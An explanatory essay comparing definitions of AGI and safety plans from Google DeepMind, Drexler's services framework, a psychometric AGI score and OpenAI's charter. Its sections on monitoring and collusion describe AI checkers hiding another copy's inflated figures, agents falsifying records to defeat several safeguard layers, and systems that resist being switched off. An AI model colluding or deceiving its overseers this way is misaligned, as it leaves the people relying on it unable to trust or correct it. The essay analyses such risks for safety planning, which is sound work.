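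The case for deferring any safety work rests on the assumption that AI progress is continuous, meaning that AI improves gradually as inputs such as research effort increase. This assumption doesn't limit how much AI can improve in a year. If automated researchers did ten years' worth of work in one year, and AI improved as much as that work would normally allow, progress would still count as continuous, but people would have a tenth of the usual time to notice a new danger and respond.

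### Why the plan leaves out mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, by which safeguards would help. In misuse, the user is the adversary. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, restrict who may use it, monitor what users do and protect the model from theft. Testers then try to get past these measures.

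With misalignment, the adversary is the AI system itself, and the plan has two lines of defence. The first is to train the system well, which is difficult once its work is too advanced for people to judge. One proposed remedy is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, who would have missed those flaws without help. The second assumes that training has failed, so the developer limits the system's permissions and monitors it constantly, as it would an employee who might be a spy.

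A mistake is harm that a system causes without knowing it. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and overloads it. No adversary is looking for weak points in such cases, so they expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well as it does for human error. They think a mistake might still do severe harm in two settings: military use, where competition pushes people to deploy systems too early, and research that produces a dangerous technology by accident. The second exception is a problem for a plan about level 4, because systems that outperform 99% of scientists would presumably do a great deal of research.

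Structural risks are out of scope because each tends to need its own solution, and often new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. The examples range from people neglecting friends for AI companions to humanity gradually handing its political and economic decisions to AI. Shah and colleagues still describe governance as at least as important as the technical work.

They also point out a weakness in their protections against misuse, which assume that dangerous abilities will arise in advanced models that a few developers control. A dangerous ability might instead come from several components working together, each easy to copy. Protecting one component would then achieve little, because a criminal could rebuild it without the protection.

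### General ability without a general agent

Tomašev and colleagues build their paper around that possibility. They define AGI as an AI system that can do any task people can routinely do. They wrote that no single model had come close, because each was excellent at some tasks and very bad at others. But agents with different tools and training have different gaps, so a group of them may be able to do tasks that no single member can.

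In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures, and Agent A combines everything into a summary.

This shows a division of labour, which is still a long way from general intelligence. A financial report is one kind of task, and presumably somebody designed the team. For a network to become AGI, agents would have to form teams like this for almost any task, without anyone planning it. Tomašev and colleagues think markets and shared technical standards could bring this about. With a common format for requests, an agent that lacked a skill could find and pay another agent that had it. Businesses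 would encourage this because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheap specialist is often good enough. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in the economy rather than a particular machine.

How soon this could happen depends partly on the cost of connecting agents and reorganising work around them. Firms were slow to benefit from electricity for a similar reason. If connecting agents became almost free, the network might grow faster than anyone could build safeguards for it. The network could also become general suddenly if somebody introduced a much better program for dividing up tasks.

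The network might include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own goals and hired humans only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. Their definition doesn't exempt physical tasks, but a network without robots could meet it by hiring people to do them.

They worry most about a network that nobody set out to create and that people might not recognise as AGI. A network like Tern, with its thirty models and dispatching program, worries them less because one developer put it together on purpose and could build in safeguards from the start.

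### Signs that a network has become general

Testers can examine a single system before its release, but a network that grows by itself has no release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They propose three measurements: how difficult a task the best groups can handle, how often new partnerships produce new kinds of ability, and whether some agents have formed a stable, closely connected cluster, which they call an "intelligence core".

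These signs are not an operational definition, because Tomašev and colleagues don't say how many kinds of task are enough or how close a cluster has to be. The four agents that wrote the financial report already solve a problem that none of them could solve alone, so whether a network counts as AGI depends almost entirely on the range of tasks it can do. It is also hard to show that no member could do a task alone, especially when people keep copying, deleting and restarting agents.

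Another problem arises if Agent A learns to write the whole report without help. The network would then be more capable, but this task would no longer count as evidence that it had become general, because one member could do it alone. Evaluators would therefore have to combine the signs with ordinary tests of individual agents. Tomašev and colleagues also suspect that there may be no single moment when the network becomes general, in which case they would track the growth of its abilities over time.

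### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, and the first is the design of the market in which agents trade. They would separate this market from the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure, with controlled channels in between. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Trading would automatically slow or stop if activity became dangerously fast or one group took over too much computing power.

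The design also includes prices. If one agent fills a shared database with summaries that nearly duplicate existing entries, searches become slower and less accurate for everyone, but the agent responsible pays nothing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee that works like a pollution tax. It rises with duplication, so an agent pays a lot to add text that is 95% redundant and little to add something new and verifiable.

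The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent. For example, an agent must resist manipulation, and authorised people must be able to stop it. The third is monitoring by trained people and other AI systems, who would also look for intelligence cores. The fourth consists of outside institutions: liability law, insurance, technical standards, limits on concentrated power and international agreements.

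The network plan has several layers of safeguards because each one is expected to fail sometimes. This works as long as the failures are mostly unrelated, which may be hard to achieve because the automatic brakes, the monitors and the courts would all rely heavily on the same records of what the agents had done. An agent that learned to make those records misleading could weaken all three layers at once.

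Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. The market is useful only if it affects the real world, but every channel to the real world can also let harm out. People who approve important actions might face far more requests than they could read. Safety checks cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers paid extra for certified safety. Whoever ran the central controls would have great power, and the network itself might capture them. Many of the measures don't yet exist in a workable form.

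Even so, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside one. This is plausible as long as the agents' messages mean what they appear to mean.

### Drexler's services and the reply to them

The idea that general ability need not belong to one machine predates both plans. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) called his version Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He started from the premise that people want AI to perform services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. Research and development also consists of tasks, which AI can automate one by one. Eventually AI systems could develop whatever new service people asked for, and the services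 together could then do everything an AGI could. Drexler made the same point in his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), where the comprehensiveness of the services (the "C" in CAIS) provides the generality (the "G" in AGI).

Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan, had summarized the 210-page report *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* for other AI safety researchers. According to Shah, the report's core idea was to look at how people will develop general intelligence.

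Drexler used translation to show that broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals. An excellent translation system might need to understand chemistry, history and psychology, but its job is over once it has produced the text. It has no reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Drexler concluded that a single, self-modifying AGI agent would be harder to build and more dangerous than a set of services, and no more useful.

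The main reply is that single general agents may be more competitive. If each service is very powerful, even one is hard to make safe. If the services are weak, combining them may take so much effort that a unified agent does the work better. Running a company, for example, requires thinking about money, staff and the law at the same time, and a committee of specialists can lose a lot in passing messages around. Some buyers may also want something a limited service does not offer, such as an agent that earns as much money as it can with little supervision.

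Drexler answers that coordination is itself a service, which AI could also provide. That may show that services can do the work, but it leaves open whether they can do it as fast and as cheaply as one agent. He also conceded that people would probably build AGI agents unless somebody actively prevented it, and that advanced services would make them easier to build. He hoped that safer AI would already be strong enough by then to help keep such agents under control. The objection therefore weakens his forecast that services will come first more than it weakens his advice that developers should prefer them.

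Tomašev and colleagues adopt Drexler's division of labour but are less confident that it is safe. Drexler mostly had in mind services with limited tasks, though he warned that connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, agents respond to their own incentives, and a group of them might acquire goals that no member has, as a company can.

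The competitiveness argument also applies to their forecast. They expected a network first partly because individual agents couldn't complete long tasks. For most models, they noted, the limit in software work was tasks that take a skilled person under three hours. In May 2026, METR estimated the limit for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, based on the length of tasks it completes half the time. An agent that can complete longer tasks has less need to delegate, so the single-agent route looks more likely than it did in 2025, although cost could still favour specialist agents.

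### Collusion under the two plans

Both plans have a problem with collusion, in which AI systems coordinate against the people who rely on them. Suppose a bank uses one AI system to write financial reports and a copy of it to check them. The writer inflates a figure to hide its earlier error, and the checker notices but doesn't report it.

Shah and colleagues cover this case, because both systems knowingly act against what their developer intended. A developer who argues that a system is safe because another AI monitors it must also consider that the monitor may be misaligned. The developer can have a team train or instruct the system to attempt something harmful, then check whether the monitor catches it. If the monitor fails, the same developer can retrain it or replace it with another model.

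Drexler's analysis of collusion suggests a different model would be the better choice. He expected collusion to be easier among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do, and harder among many different systems, particularly if a single honest one can expose the rest. Suppose each checker has a 30% chance of keeping quiet about an inflated figure. If five checkers decide independently, the chance that all five keep quiet is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the five are copies that react to the same report in the same way, the chance is still 30%.

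Suppose that several companies use AI agents to set prices. Economists have found, in research that Tomašev and colleagues cite, that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market, without exchanging messages. Each agent makes money for its owner, as intended, and nobody told the agents to collude. Retraining one agent might only lose its owner money. Shah and colleagues' plan leaves this problem out because it is what they call a structural risk.

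Tomašev and colleagues propose searching the record of transactions for patterns typical of price-fixing, and requiring agents to put down a deposit that they lose if they behave badly. They would keep the exact warning thresholds secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

However, some features of their market might make collusion easier by Drexler's criteria. Overseers can use permanent identities and reputations to punish cheats, but members of a cartel can also use them to recognise each other and reward loyalty. Many agents may be copies of one model, which Tomašev and colleagues count as an advantage because copies are less likely to be misaligned with each other. But agents that agree so easily may also collude more easily.

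Both plans partly cover an intermediate case, in which agents from two companies secretly cooperate against both owners. Each developer would have a misaligned system and could use Shah and colleagues' safeguards on it, but would see only its own system's part in the arrangement. A market overseer could see the whole arrangement.

### Which differences come from the definition

Shah and colleagues define AGI as a single system, but they leave out cartels like the one in the price-fixing case for other reasons. High prices are not severe harm in their sense. If the agents sold electricity and caused a weeks-long national blackout, the harm might well be severe, but it would still be structural and a single developer still couldn't fix it. They say their four risk areas apply to AI in general, so changing the definition of AGI would not bring structural risks into the plan.

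The definition affects what people test. Testers looking for a single powerful system examine each developer's product separately. Those tests would miss an ability that exists only when agents from five companies work together. If Shah and colleagues counted such a network as AGI, they would have to test combinations of agents, and they would no longer have a single place for their protections against misuse.

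Tern's developer, however, could test all thirty models together and put the protections in the dispatching program, so Shah and colleagues' plan would work fairly well for it. Whether anyone controls the whole therefore matters more here than whether a definition of AGI requires one system or allows many, and definitions don't usually mention control.

If Tomašev and colleagues made the opposite change and counted only single systems as AGI, most of their safeguards would still be useful. They would lose their main reason to look for intelligence cores, but not their reasons for fees, automatic brakes and permanent identities. They recommend this kind of market control for agents well below AGI too.

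The two definitions also set different standards of performance. A network that did everything people routinely do, but only as well as an average person, would be AGI under Tomašev and colleagues' definition but would fall short of level 4. Its overseers could understand any single piece of its work but would struggle with the quantity, so they would need automated monitoring more than help in judging superhuman ideas.

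One disagreement is about how AI progresses and doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. Shah and colleagues expect no large jump in ability from a small increase in computing power or research effort. Tomašev and colleagues think that a better program for dividing up tasks might suddenly make an existing network of agents general, and that such a program could take little work to write. If they are right, a developer could see every model improve gradually and still get no warning of what the models could do together.

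## A test score for AGI, and dangers that can come before it

Google DeepMind's levels and its two safety plans all lack a finished test for whether a system is AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, offers one. It defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of things it can do and how well it does them. Evaluators give the system a long series of tests, many of them adapted from tests for people, and add up the results to get a score between 0% and 100%, where 100% means the system is AGI.

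### From intelligence tests to a score

The choice of tests follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, named after three psychologists who used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's results rise and fall together. If people who remember stories well also tend to remember lists well, for example, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests for people now follow it.

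Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and give each a maximum of 10 points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
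| Working memory | Put a list of invented words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil, and avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
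| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each broad ability splits into narrower ones worth a few points each. Science, for example, is worth 2 of the 10 points for general knowledge. A model earns one point if it is proficient in physics, chemistry or biology, and both points if it is proficient in any two. The top grade on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American school pupils take for university credit, is enough to show proficiency in that subject. A model earns all three points for writing if its essays score 4 out of 6 on the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools. For both tests, evaluators must also check that the model has not memorised the answers.

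Some tasks have no fixed pass mark, so two graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because they would rather specify tasks than rely on particular datasets. Evaluators can then switch to a better test when one appears, or reword the questions if a developer may have trained a model on them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, one point more than the total in the table.

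The test is harder than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because a full score requires mastery of every ability on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Using the phrase without the test can lead to a very different verdict. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The psychometric definition did not, even though it also uses well-educated adults as the comparison group. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and nobody has yet checked whether others would reach the same verdicts.

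GPT-5's 57% score is from 2025. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published score for a 2026 model. Parts of the profile are probably out of date. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) wrote in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that models were still below the human level on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but Claude Opus 5 has since come close to a perfect score on the first version.

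### Averages and bottlenecks

The total score is the arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and zero for long-term memory storage would still earn 9 points towards AGI for its speed. Reynolds doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They therefore advise evaluators to report all ten results along with the total.

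Another option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root. For GPT-5 this gives:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

GPT-4 also gets zero, so the geometric mean shows no progress between the two models, even though GPT-5 did better on seven of the ten abilities.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. It uses a formula that includes both means as special cases, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten results as percentages and p is a number that the evaluator can vary:

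M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

At p = 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more. M(p) approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. If a system had only two abilities, at 90% and 10%, the three means would be 50%, 30% and 18%. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 to get the final score.

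| | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | p = −0.5 | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati used the earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. The 16% in the middle of the table is a geometric mean, which would normally be zero when any score is zero, but Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score so that the formula still works. With the current 57% profile, this floor gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while a floor of 1% would give about 39%. No memory test is precise enough to tell a millionth from a hundredth, so much of the result depends on an arbitrary technical choice.

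Strict formulas also exaggerate small improvements. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. The arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54%.

Fourati supports the new measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-5's 24% on the new measure is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because the same models would have scored higher if the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had included more easy puzzles.

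Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability. This lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19% and its auditory processing score from 60% to almost zero, and Fourati concludes that even 24% is optimistic. But if evaluators divide abilities finely enough, almost anyone will score zero on at least one. A deaf professor would score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then reduce the professor's general intelligence score to zero.

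A high pass mark has part of the same effect without a new formula. A system with a total above 95% has lost fewer than 5 points, so it must score more than 5 out of 10 on every ability. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, uses this mark in his essay with Hiscott. He gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expects ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thinks memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

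Developers can already work around the memory problem by giving a model a very large working memory or letting it search a database of earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a large working memory takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, and that looking up facts is no substitute for learning from experience. Burnell and colleagues count built-in tools as part of the system, so they might give a good memory score to a product whose underlying model gets zero here. Their approach seems better for judging danger, since a system that looks up stored information can be as dangerous as one that remembers it.

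### What human tests measure in a machine

Psychologists calibrate their tests on people, and some researchers think this makes the tests unsuitable for AI. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's results on such tests as evidence of human-like traits. They want researchers to develop tests for AI and check that these measure what they are supposed to. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both this paper and the AGI definition.

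A test designed for humans can mislead when it is given to an AI model. One example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people when they get the problems as pictures, but gain 15 to 40 points and do better than most people when they get the same problems as text. A low score on the picture version, which would suggest weak reasoning in a person with normal sight, may only mean that one of these models can't see the shapes properly.

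One reply is that the definition is mainly about whether a system can do certain tasks. If a model can find the warranty period in a product manual, it has that skill, however it works inside. This reply works for single tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues also say that they test for the underlying abilities that people have. Testing for those abilities would let an evaluator predict how a model does on tasks outside the test, though that prediction needs evidence from machines.

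In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, so scores on a few tests are some evidence of abilities those tests don't cover. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in AI models' published results on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. It accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived.

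Four models are far too few for a firm conclusion, and Krakauer treats the findings as provisional. The correlations also arise partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. But if the factor is weakening, a model's results on ten abilities will become less useful for predicting an eleventh, such as designing a pathogen.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, raises a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can study a human intelligence test, work out how to solve its problems, and write the solution into their program. Rewording the questions helps against memorised answers but less against a method built for one type of puzzle. Chollet would leave stored knowledge out of tests of generality and measure how well a system acquires new skills.

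This would lower GPT-5's result considerably. It has 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for the other seven abilities, or 40%. That may be a fairer measure of generality, but it would be a worse warning of misuse, because a recipe for a poison is just as useful to an attacker whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

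Khoja and Hiscott defend the score as a way to make forecasts comparable. Ada and Bruno, for example, could both estimate when a model will score above 95%, but they would still need to ask which dangers might come before then.

### Six systems defined by what they can do

Hendrycks and colleagues define six other types of AI separately from AGI, and say that some may arrive before it and others after. They don't propose safeguards for these types, so the last column of the table is inferred from the definitions.

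| System | What it can do | Main danger | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Misuse by someone who wants to kill on a large scale | Refusals, checks on users, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, financial systems or defence networks | Misuse by states or criminals | Restricted access, with defenders given access first |
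| Self-sustaining AI | Run by itself indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence | A misaligned system that nobody can switch off | Secure test environments, monitoring, and identity checks by companies that rent out computers |
| Recursive AI | Do all the research and development that leads to much better AI, without people | Progress too fast for people to check | Human approval and outside inspection of research inside the developer |
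| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains | Misalignment that people can't correct | Evidence of reliable control before anyone builds it |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people | Structural harm, as people lose their income and bargaining power | Public policy on taxes, income and ownership |

A danger can come before AGI because it requires only some of the ten abilities. Designing a pathogen doesn't require recognising rhythms, for example, but a model that can't recognise them loses a point. The skills that matter most for a pandemic also barely affect the AGI score. Biology counts for at most 1 point, which a model can earn with school-level knowledge. The model could then become a better virologist than anyone alive without raising its score.

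A rule that required protections against biological misuse above a certain AGI score would therefore take effect at the wrong time, and it would be easy to evade. If the rule used the geometric mean, a developer could reduce the score to zero by switching off long-term memory, while keeping all the model's knowledge of viruses. Under the arithmetic mean, the same change would lower the score by at most 10 points.

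The wording of the pandemic definition may also be too strict. Read literally, it excludes a system that guides a person through the laboratory work, because the system does not "produce" the pathogen itself, although the result could be just as deadly. Shah and colleagues' threshold for protections would apply sooner, when a system could seriously help an attacker.

Refusals are less suitable for cyberwarfare AI, because defenders also need to find the weak points in their own networks. If a model refused all such work, defenders would be worse off against attackers who had another tool. Restricted access works better, provided defenders have enough time to fix what they find before similar models become widely available.

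In both of these cases, a human user can make up for the system's weaknesses. Somebody planning a cyberattack can keep notes for a model with no long-term memory. A self-sustaining AI has no such helper once it has escaped human control. Its memory storage and planning scores are therefore a much better guide to this danger than its total score, which is a good reason to publish the whole profile. But planning is worth only 1 point out of 100, and none of the ten abilities covers whether a system would try to avoid being switched off. Evaluators would have to test that separately.

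Recursive AI could arrive before AGI because AI research is mostly text, mathematics and code, which even a deaf and nearly blind system might handle. The definition of recursive AI also requires the system to do all the work without people. If AI did 95% of the work almost instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their usual pace, research could go up to twenty times as fast (1 / 0.05 = 20), but the system would still not count as recursive AI. Inspectors who waited for full automation would miss most of the acceleration. They would also miss it if they examined only released products, because a developer can use a model for its own research long before releasing it.

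The score can't identify superintelligence, because it stops at 100%. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a system that was much better at mathematics would get the same 10 points. A developer that looked only at the total score couldn't distinguish a system as capable as a well-educated adult from one that no person could supervise.

Replacement AI is the only one of the six whose definition includes cost. It also includes physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues leave both physical work and economic value out of their definition of AGI, and they reject profit as a measure because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. Tern's price and its lack of a body would each rule it out as replacement AI. But serious harm could begin long before a system did almost all tasks. A system that did a third of all paid work more cheaply than people would fall well short of the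 definition, but it could still put millions of people out of work. A government deciding when to expand income support would learn more from wage and employment figures than from any test of the system.

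## OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on economic value, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out of theirs. The company's charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two commitments came to depend on this definition. In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project under certain conditions. In 2019, it signed a contract with Microsoft that treated AGI differently from everything OpenAI built before AGI.

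### The definition, word by word

The charter does not define "highly autonomous". Suppose a system can draft legal agreements without help, but the law requires a solicitor to sign each one. The signature rule would not affect whether the system counts as AGI if autonomy means the ability to work alone, but if it means actually working alone, a parliament could prevent the system from qualifying by keeping the rule.

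The charter's definition uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialised models might qualify together, although the phrase could also mean that each system must do most work by itself. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used the singular, "a highly autonomous system", but otherwise followed the charter. A developer with many specialised models would therefore have a better case for claiming AGI under the charter than under the contract.

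A system that only equals people doesn't "outperform" them unless being cheaper or faster counts as better performance, and an employer would probably say it does.

The charter also doesn't say which "humans" it means. Morris and colleagues matched the definition to their "exceptional" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but "humans" could also mean typical workers. The comparison depends, too, on what tools people may use. An accountant with an AI assistant is harder to outperform than one with a calculator, so the standard rises as people get better tools.

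"Economically valuable work" includes nursing and bricklaying as well as office work, so the charter's definition is stricter than definitions limited to cognitive tasks. The phrase probably excludes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, even though nannies are paid to provide the same care.

OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. When it announced Microsoft's investment, OpenAI (2019) wrote of a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, as if it combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A 2024 version of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". An AI system with the abilities of a brilliant scientist and composer but no body might meet both descriptions and still be unable to do most of the work that people pay for.

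### Three ways to count "most"

In a hypothetical small island economy with four kinds of work, an AI system outperforms people at every task in the first two kinds and at none in the other two.

| Kind of work | Distinct tasks | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | Does the AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional desk work | 50 | 1,500 | $80 | $120,000 | Yes |
| Clerical work | 20 | 2,500 | $20 | $50,000 | Yes |
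| Care and cleaning | 10 | 4,000 | $20 | $80,000 | No |
| Building and repair | 20 | 2,000 | $30 | $60,000 | No |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 | | $310,000 | |
| The AI's share | 70% | 40% | | 55% | |

The AI outperforms people at most work when work is measured by tasks or wages, but not when it is measured by hours. The number of tasks is the easiest measure to manipulate, because anyone can split "prepare the accounts" into ten tasks or describe all of cleaning as one. Hours are a better guide to how many people the system might replace, and wages to how much income is at stake. If "work" meant only work at a computer, the AI would outperform people at 100% of it by all three measures.

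Measuring value by wages has another problem, because competition may push down the price of desk work once the AI takes it over. Suppose the island still buys the same 4,000 hours' worth of desk work, but at a fifth of the old price. It then spends $34,000 on that work and $140,000 on the rest. The AI's share of the value falls from 55% to 20%, so the AI no longer does "most" of the work, even though it hasn't become worse at anything. An evaluator could avoid this by using the wages of a fixed year, but the charter doesn't name one.

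### Testing AI on paid work

Two tests from 2025 measure how much paid work AI can do, and their results differ widely. For one of them, GDPval, OpenAI chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American economic output, then 44 occupations in those sectors with high total wages and mostly computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under 48% of the comparisons.

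The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released a month later, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields that include animation, architecture, product design and video games. A freelancer had already completed each project, and graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

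These scores are for 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but they still help explain why such tests disagree. One reason is that the tests use different tasks. GDPval's tasks mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit a language model, while many of the freelance projects require the AI to check how something looks, sounds or moves.

The freelance projects also took people longer, about 29 hours on average against about 7 for a GDPval task, and longer projects give a system more chances to fail. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time would score 80% on a test of single steps but only about 11% on a test of projects that need ten steps in a row (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), if its failures are independent and it can't repair them.

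The percentages also have different meanings. A model exactly as good as the experts would score at least 50% on GDPval, because ties count in its favour. A score of 48% therefore puts a model close to the experts on these tasks, but it doesn't mean the model could take over 48% of their work. On the Remote Labor Index, a score of 2.5% means the agent delivered acceptable work on 6 of the 240 projects.

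Neither test settles whether AI meets the charter's definition. Both leave out physical work, which accounts for 60% of the hours on the imaginary island. In both, the system also receives its instructions at the start, whereas a good part of many jobs is finding out what a client wants. Forecasting surveys about the full automation of labour avoid the word "most", but they still need a definition of labour.

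### The promise to stop competing

In its charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

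The trigger corresponds to about a 29% chance of success a year if the chance is the same in both years, since 1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.5. The charter doesn't say who estimates the chance, and the estimate depends on the definition of AGI. A forecaster who counts work by tasks might give a rival a 60% chance of AGI within two years, while one who counts by hours might give it 20%. Even if the two agreed completely about what the rival's system will be able to do, OpenAI would have to help the rival under the first estimate but not the second.

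The words "before we do" are hard to apply in a close race. Suppose OpenAI gives its rival a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 60% chance. The rival has passed the example trigger, but OpenAI can say it expects to build AGI first, and the rival can say the same about itself. The promise is clearest when one project is far ahead, but there is much less of a race to stop in that case.

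OpenAI would also decide whether the rival was safety-conscious, and if it decided yes, it would lose its own business. The charter doesn't specify what OpenAI would have to give up either. It might stop training new models but go on selling the old ones, or it might lend the rival its researchers and computers. The rival would have to agree, and competition authorities might object to a deal between two leading companies. The promise wouldn't apply if the leading project were careless. That is reasonable, since nobody should help a reckless developer go faster, but it means the promise doesn't cover the most dangerous kind of race.

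Even a vague promise can have some value. Employees and critics can quote it, and a company may find it harder to justify racing its competitors after publicly saying it would stop.

In April 2026, however, OpenAI published a new set of principles without this promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious safety problems. He doesn't define AGI or say whether the charter's promise still holds. Cooperation would now depend on an unsolved safety problem rather than a rival's progress towards AGI. That makes more sense as a reason to pause, because a serious problem can appear before AGI does. But it commits OpenAI to much less, since the company no longer says it would give way to anyone.

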